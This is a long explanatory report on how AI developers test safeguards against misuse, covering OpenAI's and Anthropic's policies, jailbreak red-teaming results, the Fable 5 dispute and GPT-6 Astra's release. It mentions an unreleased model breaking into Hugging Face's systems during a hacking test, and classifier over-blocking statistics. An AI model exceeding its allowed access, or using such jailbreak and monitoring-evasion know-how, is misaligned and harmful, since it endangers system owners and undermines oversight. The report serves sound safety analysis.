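# Safeguard evaluations: testing whether protections against AI misuse work

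## Why testing safeguards became separate from testing capabilities

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. They usually worry about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model that could coach a person with little training through making a pathogen would be dangerous if some people used it, and a company that sells access to the public does not know who its users are. So the companies add safeguards (also called mitigations), which are measures to stop people from getting harmful help. The most familiar is refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline certain requests. Other safeguards sit outside the model. A classifier, for instance, is a separate model that inspects requests, answers or the main model's internal activity and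 flags or blocks anything harmful. Developers can also monitor accounts, ban some of them, and reserve certain abilities for vetted customers.

Two kinds of test help determine whether such a product is safe to release. In a capability evaluation, testers remove or bypass the safeguards as far as they can to find out what the model can do. In a safeguard evaluation, they test whether the deployed system's safeguards withstand attempts to get past them. OpenAI's first published rules for releasing dangerous models did not distinguish between the two, and the company kept that approach until April 2025.

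### How the set-ups differ

When a model refuses a question about growing a virus, a tester measuring its capabilities doesn't learn whether it knows the answer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff therefore test a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may mean building a separate variant. They also use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic's equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), explains the reasoning most clearly. Under the policy, testers assume that an attacker could steal the model or find a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. They therefore test models without the safety training that could hide what the models can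 do.

Safeguard testers attack the product as customers receive it, with refusals, classifiers and account monitoring all switched on. This is called red-teaming, in which skilled people or automated tools attack a system to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer may not help a would-be attacker much. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages, from ideation to release, and a person working through them would have many questions. Red-teamers therefore most want to find a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain.

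The two kinds of test also examine different things, since capability is a property of the model and safeguards are mostly a property of the product. A company can put the same model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) behind heavy filtering in one service and light filtering in another, or publish them for anyone to download, and the capability result would be the same in each case. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that its red-teaming standard may be "difficult or impossible" to meet for published weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards with a little further training.

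Capability and safeguard evaluations go wrong in the same direction. Testers who don't try hard enough miss abilities in the first and holes in the second, and both mistakes make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI treats any one-off capability result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a model after its release. Similarly, a failed attack on a safeguard shows only that those attackers did not get through with the time and access they had.

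### When a capability test was enough

For the first few years of this kind of testing, nobody needed strong evidence that safeguards worked. The companies had organised their policies around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent applies to a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model falls well short of such a threshold with its safeguards off, an attacker gains very little by breaking the safeguards. Failures to refuse harmful requests are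 then more an embarrassment than a danger, and the developer can justify release on the capability test alone.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, because even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI was judging its own releases against thresholds it had set itself, but outside evidence from the period does not contradict its account. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported in February 2024 that models and web search gave users broadly the same level of information in many instances, though models added some value as coaches and troubleshooters. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it also concluded that the models of the day might make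 a novice more capable at a limited number of hacking tasks. That conclusion rested on expert judgement, with no comparison group of people working unaided.

The same report found that the models' safeguards were poor. Working with another firm, Faculty AI, the institute found that users could break them immediately with basic prompting and get help with a dual-use task, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful applications. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours and were within reach of relatively unskilled people, and in some cases the safeguards did not trigger at all. The main obstacle to a malicious user causing serious harm was therefore the models' lack of knowledge. That obstacle could not last, since the institute saw accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

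By April 2025 OpenAI considered itself "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Once a model crosses that threshold, a capability test can no longer justify releasing it and can only show that it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy is stricter about when this happens. If the company cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it, and must then show that its safeguards are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Developers then need a different kind of evidence to assess residual risk, the risk of harm that remains with the safeguards in place.

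### OpenAI's post-mitigation scores

OpenAI's original approach to testing safeguards was to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards in place. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, staff graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories, once without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and once with them ("post-mitigation"). OpenAI could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below, and could continue developing only those with a post-mitigation score of high or below.

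In one entry of the document's mock scorecard, a model with some help can complete a certain share of paid freelance tasks, and the figure drops to 0% after mitigations. The deployment rule was still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI restated it in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). OpenAI's new framework dropped the rule two months later. Its change log lists, among other revisions, a move beyond "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" towards a more thorough assessment of each safeguard and how well it works.

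A hypothetical example shows the flaw, which the change log does not explain. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge when its safeguards are off. The developer adds refusal training and a classifier, runs the same questions again, and the score falls to 2%. Under the 2023 scheme, this fortyfold reduction looks like a large improvement, and the model's grade might well drop from high to low. Then a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak, puts it in front of each question, and the score rises back to 78%.

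All of these figures are correct, but the 2% describes only a user who asks plainly and gives up when the model refuses. That figure is useful because it covers curious teenagers and people acting on impulse, but a person determined enough to build a weapon is unlikely to stop at the first refusal. For anyone with the jailbreak, the safeguards lower the score only from 80% to 78%. The test questions were not designed to detect this difference, because they were written to measure what the model knows. When they are put politely to a model instructed to refuse, they measure only whether it refuses polite questions.

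In the 2023 document, OpenAI did commit to looking for the "worst known case" after mitigations as well as before them. A team that followed this commitment would have searched for the jailbreak and reported 78%. That figure would have described the risk better than 2%, but still not very well, because it doesn't reflect how much effort it took to find the jailbreak. Two products could both score 80, 2 and 78 even if an amateur could jailbreak one in an afternoon, while jailbreaking the other took a team of specialists several months and dozens of banned accounts.

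A post-mitigation capability score can reflect a safeguard only if the safeguard changes the model's answers. The 2023 framework names restricting deployment to trusted parties as a potentially effective mitigation, and it probably is one, but a model that scored 80% on biology questions before the restriction would still score 80% after it. Monitoring that catches a malicious user on the third day would also leave the score much the same. OpenAI seems to have had such safeguards in mind when it wrote, elsewhere in the 2025 change log, that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

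### How the separation entered policy and law

The vocabulary developed piecemeal, and the AI Safety Institute made safeguards a separate category before it had fully separated the methods for testing safeguards from those for testing capabilities. When it set out its areas of testing in February 2024, it listed safeguards alongside misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems, and defined the work as evaluating "the strength and efficacy of safety components" against threats that could get around them. But the same document defines evaluations as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system", and its definition of red-teaming covers both probing what a model can do and breaking its safeguards.

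Anthropic formalized the division in October 2024, when it rewrote its policy around a capability assessment and a safeguards assessment, each with a written report. OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The second sets out a developer's safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the pair "parallels" Anthropic's. By the time the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported on how its field handles mitigations, "safeguard evaluations" was an ordinary term, and the open problem had become how to use their results to estimate the remaining risk. According to the Forum, some developers and outside researchers are exploring formats modelled on the safety case used in other industries, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

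Legislators have since picked up the distinction, more precisely in the European Union than in California. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Under that chapter, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must assess how effective their safety mitigations are, "including under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking, and must do so more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on those mitigations. They must consider whether the measures work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Their report to the EU's AI Office must also compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk from the fully elicited model.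 This is close to OpenAI's old pair of scores, except that the Code requires adversarial testing. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's powers include access to models for evaluation and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and comply with a framework describing how they approach, among other things, reviewing the adequacy of mitigations before deployment and using third parties to assess whether the mitigations are effective. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures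 and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and mitigate the risks. The European text goes further on method, but it also leaves developers to define and justify what level of risk is acceptable.

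## Anthropic: the 2025 safeguards report and the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has twice had to defend its safeguards in public. In May 2025 it published an argument that its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons met a standard it had set itself. In June 2026 a US government order led it to withdraw its newest models for almost three weeks over a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. No published standard covered the safeguards involved in the 2026 dispute.

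### The ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is the baseline and includes refusal training, automated detection of misuse and a channel for reporting problems. Version 2 of the policy, an October 2024 rewrite, separated the capability assessment from the safeguards assessment. It requires ASL-3 protections for any model that Anthropic must treat as having reached the CBRN threshold. ASL-3 combines security measures against theft of the model's weights with deployment measures against misuse by customers.

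Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets seven criteria for deployment. The company must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways someone could misuse the system catastrophically. It must build several layers of defence, red-team them, and show that it will find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they matter little. It must decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable. If trusted users get a version with fewer safeguards, other controls must give equal assurance. The company must also document how a model meets these criteria when another company hosts it.

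The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a pass mark. Attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" must be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Most of these terms require judgement. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to set the number of hours, the level of access or the pass-fail rule, because the right threshold depends on how well it monitors users and how fast it can respond.

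Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" that the company has met the standard. They generally seek comments from experts inside and outside the company, though not always before deciding. Before going ahead, they must share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the directors, but neither body has a vote on it.

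### The threat and the defences

Anthropic's policy requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that people could reasonably read this as a promise to block every path to harm. Anthropic adopts a looser reading that requires it to identify the most likely paths and put "significant obstacles" in the way, because, it argues, nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe well enough to set a numerical target. When it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were freely available and almost anyone could use them. It defined success as ending that situation, which is much easier to demonstrate than safety.

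Anthropic focuses on an attacker who has a basic scientific education but no weapons expertise, and who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. This attacker would want a "highly effective universal jailbreak", the company's term for one that works across the whole subject and leaves the answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's. Anthropic developed this threat model with help from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others. It provisionally excluded an attacker who gets a good plan in one short session and carries it out alone, though it said it had no confident view of how likely this is.

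Anthropic's first layer of defence is refusal training. The second is Constitutional Classifiers, language models that screen requests and answers in real time. More powerful classifiers, which don't need to be fast, search conversations afterwards for signs of a jailbreak. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. It vets some customers by hand and lets them use the model without the blocking classifiers. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but fixing a deeper flaw could take weeks or months.

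### The red-teaming evidence

The largest body of evidence comes from a public challenge in which people attacked an earlier set of classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons. They had to extract answers to eight questions and got feedback on how complete each answer was. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. In an earlier trial, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

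Anthropic also argues that a jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned about 70% of the marks that the unguarded model's answers did. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers did better, by 4.8 to 4.4. On six of the eight, the average jailbroken score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Anthropic acknowledges that this is probably because people moved on as soon as they had passed. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how good the answers could have become.

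Anthropic tested this better in a small experiment that gave 24 novices up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. This design measures what an attacker gains after breaking the safeguard, which is what matters most. But with eight people in each group, it could have detected only a large difference, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

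A bigger weakness of the human red-teaming is that Anthropic did not release the system that people attacked. The classifiers it deployed were smaller and meant to block fewer innocent requests, so Anthropic accepts that they might be less robust. To compare the two systems, it ran both against a stored set of earlier attacks. The system that people had attacked blocked 93.1%, and the released one blocked 98.3%. The released system also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaking tricks to 25 harmful biology questions. These results are reassuring about known attacks. The 33 and 50 hours measure the effort needed to invent a new attack, and Anthropic gave no such figure for the system it released.

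Bounty hunters and other red-teamers found several jailbreaks that worked against the newer classifiers. Most produced badly degraded answers, "but this has varied", and Anthropic reports that it found an effective fix for each. To test how well it could fix jailbreaks in general, Anthropic sorted about 16,000 past attack prompts by date. It had language models write variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variations, and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took an hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could add days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

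### From the evidence to the verdict

In arguing that it met the standard, Anthropic assumes that the attacker needs sustained help, and so needs a jailbreak that keeps working. It says good universal jailbreaks are hard to find, and that it will probably notice when one becomes public and can usually fix it fast. It therefore expects such jailbreaks to be publicly available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It shows no calculation behind that ratio, which would allow between about 36 and 73 days a year. Someone who needed weeks of steady advice would keep losing access, but the attacker Anthropic set aside, who needs only one good session, could use any of those days.

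Anthropic considers six other routes and judges them all unlikely, mostly through reasoning rather than testing. The attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a stolen copy that someone else has distributed, or piece together an answer by asking harmless-looking questions. The private jailbreak is the hardest to dismiss. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and red-teamers did. But four people in the public challenge got answers to all eight questions, though against older classifiers, and an attacker who did something similar would have no reason to report it.

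Outsiders cannot check the whole argument. Anthropic marked the details of its threat models, which are its evidence for the first of the seven criteria, "internal only". It also withheld its evidence for the last criterion, on models that other companies host, and did not say exactly how many jailbreaks people had found in the newer classifiers. Readers can judge whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions but cannot examine the assumptions in detail. There is good reason to keep plausible routes to a weapon secret, but this means that only someone allowed to see the full version could check the argument independently, and version 2 of the policy did not require such a check.

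### Version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as before for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. It now assesses its safeguards in a broader Risk Report, which covers all its public models and comes out every three to six months. In the report, Anthropic must describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Instead of the seven criteria, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has recommendations for the whole industry, which call for developers to make "a strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to satisfy the recommendation on known chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it.

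The company gives two reasons. First, the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Second, it found lists of required controls too rigid for models that do not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt some of the old requirements "were distorting our safety efforts".

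Version 3 also introduced outside review of the full report, but requires it only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not qualify. An April update gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose where it has made redactions.

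The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that no independent party judges whether an argument is a "strong argument." "Presumably Anthropic decides whether Anthropic made a strong argument," he writes, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He thinks the old safety levels were valuable because they constrained the company. In his view, the new policy has no check that a model must pass before release, and outside reviews are likely to arrive too late. He also sees danger in the obvious alternative of giving a government an arbitrary veto.

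Some of this applied to version 2 as well, since the same two executives made the decision. The larger change is in what happens if Anthropic cannot show that a model's safeguards are adequate. Version 2 required it to restrict the model, whereas version 3 commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model. The research centre GovAI takes a milder view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the added transparency, notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself, and would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place promises it will not keep.

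Neither version set a threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed them as a capability that needed more study, and Mowshowitz noticed that version 3 dropped them. Four months later, Anthropic released a model whose main danger was hacking.

### The Fable 5 restriction

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that it had set these classifiers to err on the side of blocking and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Na Penn, one of its heads of product, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails"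 (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

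According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, but the company understood that it was about a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that the new technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that if the government recalled every company's products over such findings, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

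On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The company also gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight of the models it named, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

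This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because results on easy targets don't show whether the technique would have worked on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported.

Anthropic also argued that the safeguards had failed where failure would do little harm. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. That classification fits the search for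 simple vulnerabilities, which defenders do every day. It fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic included exploit development in a list, published shortly afterwards, of high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block.

The two sides settled the dispute with a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the government's order, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

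Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #76*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic's policy had required only the company's own approval.

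### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Part of the trouble, in Anthropic's view, was that companies and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Security researchers have long had a standard score for software flaws. Anthropic is drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published has four parts:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
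- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner can detect it.

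If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's finding would probably score zero too. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale on which its own defence is decisive. Scoring jailbreaks this way is still sensible, because a developer has to decide which ones to fix first and should not spend time on those that give attackers nothing.

The new scale is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because its baseline changes over time. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic measured harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. The new scale compares a jailbreak with whatever is available at the time, including other companies' AI models. As those models improve, the same dangerous output gets a lower score, even though attackers as a whole have become more capable.

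Anthropic later said that users of the models it released in September would see 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biological questions, and that some would see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Developers had complained about the interventions, and the founder of one company that routes requests between models told Axios that they were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Either a more accurate classifier or a smaller safety margin would produce such a drop, and only new red-teaming could show which one did.

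## OpenAI: the Preparedness Framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Since April 2025, OpenAI's staff have had to argue for each release that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but they have no equivalent of Anthropic's seven criteria. OpenAI defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In September 2026, the company decided that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards met this standard. Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and its policy did not yet specify what safeguards would be sufficient at that level.

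### Building the argument

The process starts with a Capabilities Report, which collects a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff identify how the planned release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each route to harm, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works. They then write a Safeguards Report, which should match the routes to harm with their safeguards, detail how effective those safeguards are, assess the residual risk, and list any notable limitations in the evidence. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested, so a new model may involve little new safeguard testing.

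For misuse, staff must show that at least one of three claims covers every plausible known route to severe harm. Robustness is the claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. Usage monitoring is the claim that OpenAI will stop or catch these users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Trust-based access is the claim that the people who get the model will not misuse it.

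Since one claim can be enough, OpenAI could in principle release a model that people can jailbreak, provided it catches them in time. Relying on detection is reasonable against someone building a biological weapon, who needs sustained help, but riskier against a hacker, who keeps a working exploit after OpenAI closes the account.

OpenAI lists the kinds of evidence that could support each claim. For robustness, it suggests measuring red-teamers' success relative to the resources they spent, which its old method of re-running capability tests left out. It also suggests jailbreak bounties, benchmarks, and a count of the jailbreaks found in earlier products. For monitoring, testers could measure how many attacks the monitors miss, how long OpenAI takes to patch a new jailbreak, and how much it costs a red-teamer to open a certain number of accounts undetected. For trust-based access, its only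 suggestion is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. A patient attacker could pass that test by behaving well for a while.

In his critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who scrutinises AI companies' safety policies, regards these routes to preventing misuse as valid, except for the count of past jailbreaks. He doesn't see how that count could give much reassurance about a sophisticated team that repeatedly jailbreaks a new model, and for some kinds of harm even one such team would be too many.

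### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more testing, better safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's board had under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which gave it no vote on the equivalent decision.

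Stein-Perlman doubts that the group, the committee or the board would successfully oppose a release. He recommends thinking of OpenAI "as doing whatever leadership wants". The text can't settle this judgement about the company's character, but it does show that the board depends on reports from the executives it would be overruling.

Outsiders stress-test the safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. The 2023 version of the framework promised that independent third parties would audit the company's evaluations. Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI ignored that promise, and he calls the new wording "weaker but more honest".

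The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

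Stein-Perlman likes the clause, partly because it lets OpenAI admit more easily that its safeguards are inadequate, though he does not trust the company to keep them more protective than the competitor's. Even if it did, meeting the conditions might not take much. If a competitor published the weights of a dangerous model with no effective safeguards, almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective, and it could argue that attackers would use the other model anyway. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its published case for releasing Astra.

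### How much assurance is enough

Stein-Perlman mainly objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. He finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse. The standard for High models is that safeguards should sufficiently minimise the risk, and he points out that the same standard would fit any dangerous model.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will identify, for each safeguard, a way of measuring efficacy "and an efficacy threshold". Staff therefore have to name a level that counts as good enough, and cannot just report that a classifier blocks most attacks.

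This only partly answers the objection. The framework gives no example of such a threshold, does not require staff to set it before they see the results, and does not list it among the four contents of the Safeguards Report. A model that refuses 91.5% of jailbreaks would pass if staff set the threshold at 90% but fail if they set it at 95%. Thresholds for individual safeguards also don't amount to a threshold for the whole system, because one attack may defeat several safeguards at once. Stein-Perlman is therefore right about the overall standard, although OpenAI did commit to setting thresholds for individual safeguards.

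### Astra's route to release

During a test of its hacking ability in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still tightening its research security when Astra's results came in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal.

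OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

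The Critical rating rested partly on laboratory tests against real software. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the browser's usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

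### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

As its main figure for robustness, OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explained that OpenAI had tested the model without the classifiers that screen traffic in the product, so the product is probably harder to break. OpenAI had also generated the prompts with AI attackers instructed to jailbreak its past models, so Sol was likely to do badly, and the gap probably overstates the improvement.

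Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model is less likely to have merely learned one attacker's habits. But the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. OpenAI also ran attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a series. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The fixed test had five categories, covering biology, violence and hacking. Astra did worst on hacking, the only domain in which OpenAI rates it Critical.

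To test the system as a whole, OpenAI relied mostly on red-teaming. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. The searchers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers cannot. They tried previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. This testing resembles the method that OpenAI abandoned in 2025, but the important difference is that someone is now trying to defeat the safeguards.

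The search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them. It does not say how many jailbreaks it found, so readers have only the resources half of the "success per resources" measure. It also does not report the time to patch.

Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguards through a special interface that showed which layer had blocked them, which made this a harder test of the safeguards than attacks on the ordinary product. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated its severity partly by how much of its skill the model kept. These criteria are a sensible way to exclude trivial findings. But OpenAI does not name the firms or say how many hours they spent. Anthropic's public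 challenge did give an estimate of the effort a successful attack took, although for an older system.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The test did not use jailbreaks. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that failing answers can vary a good deal in how dangerous they are.

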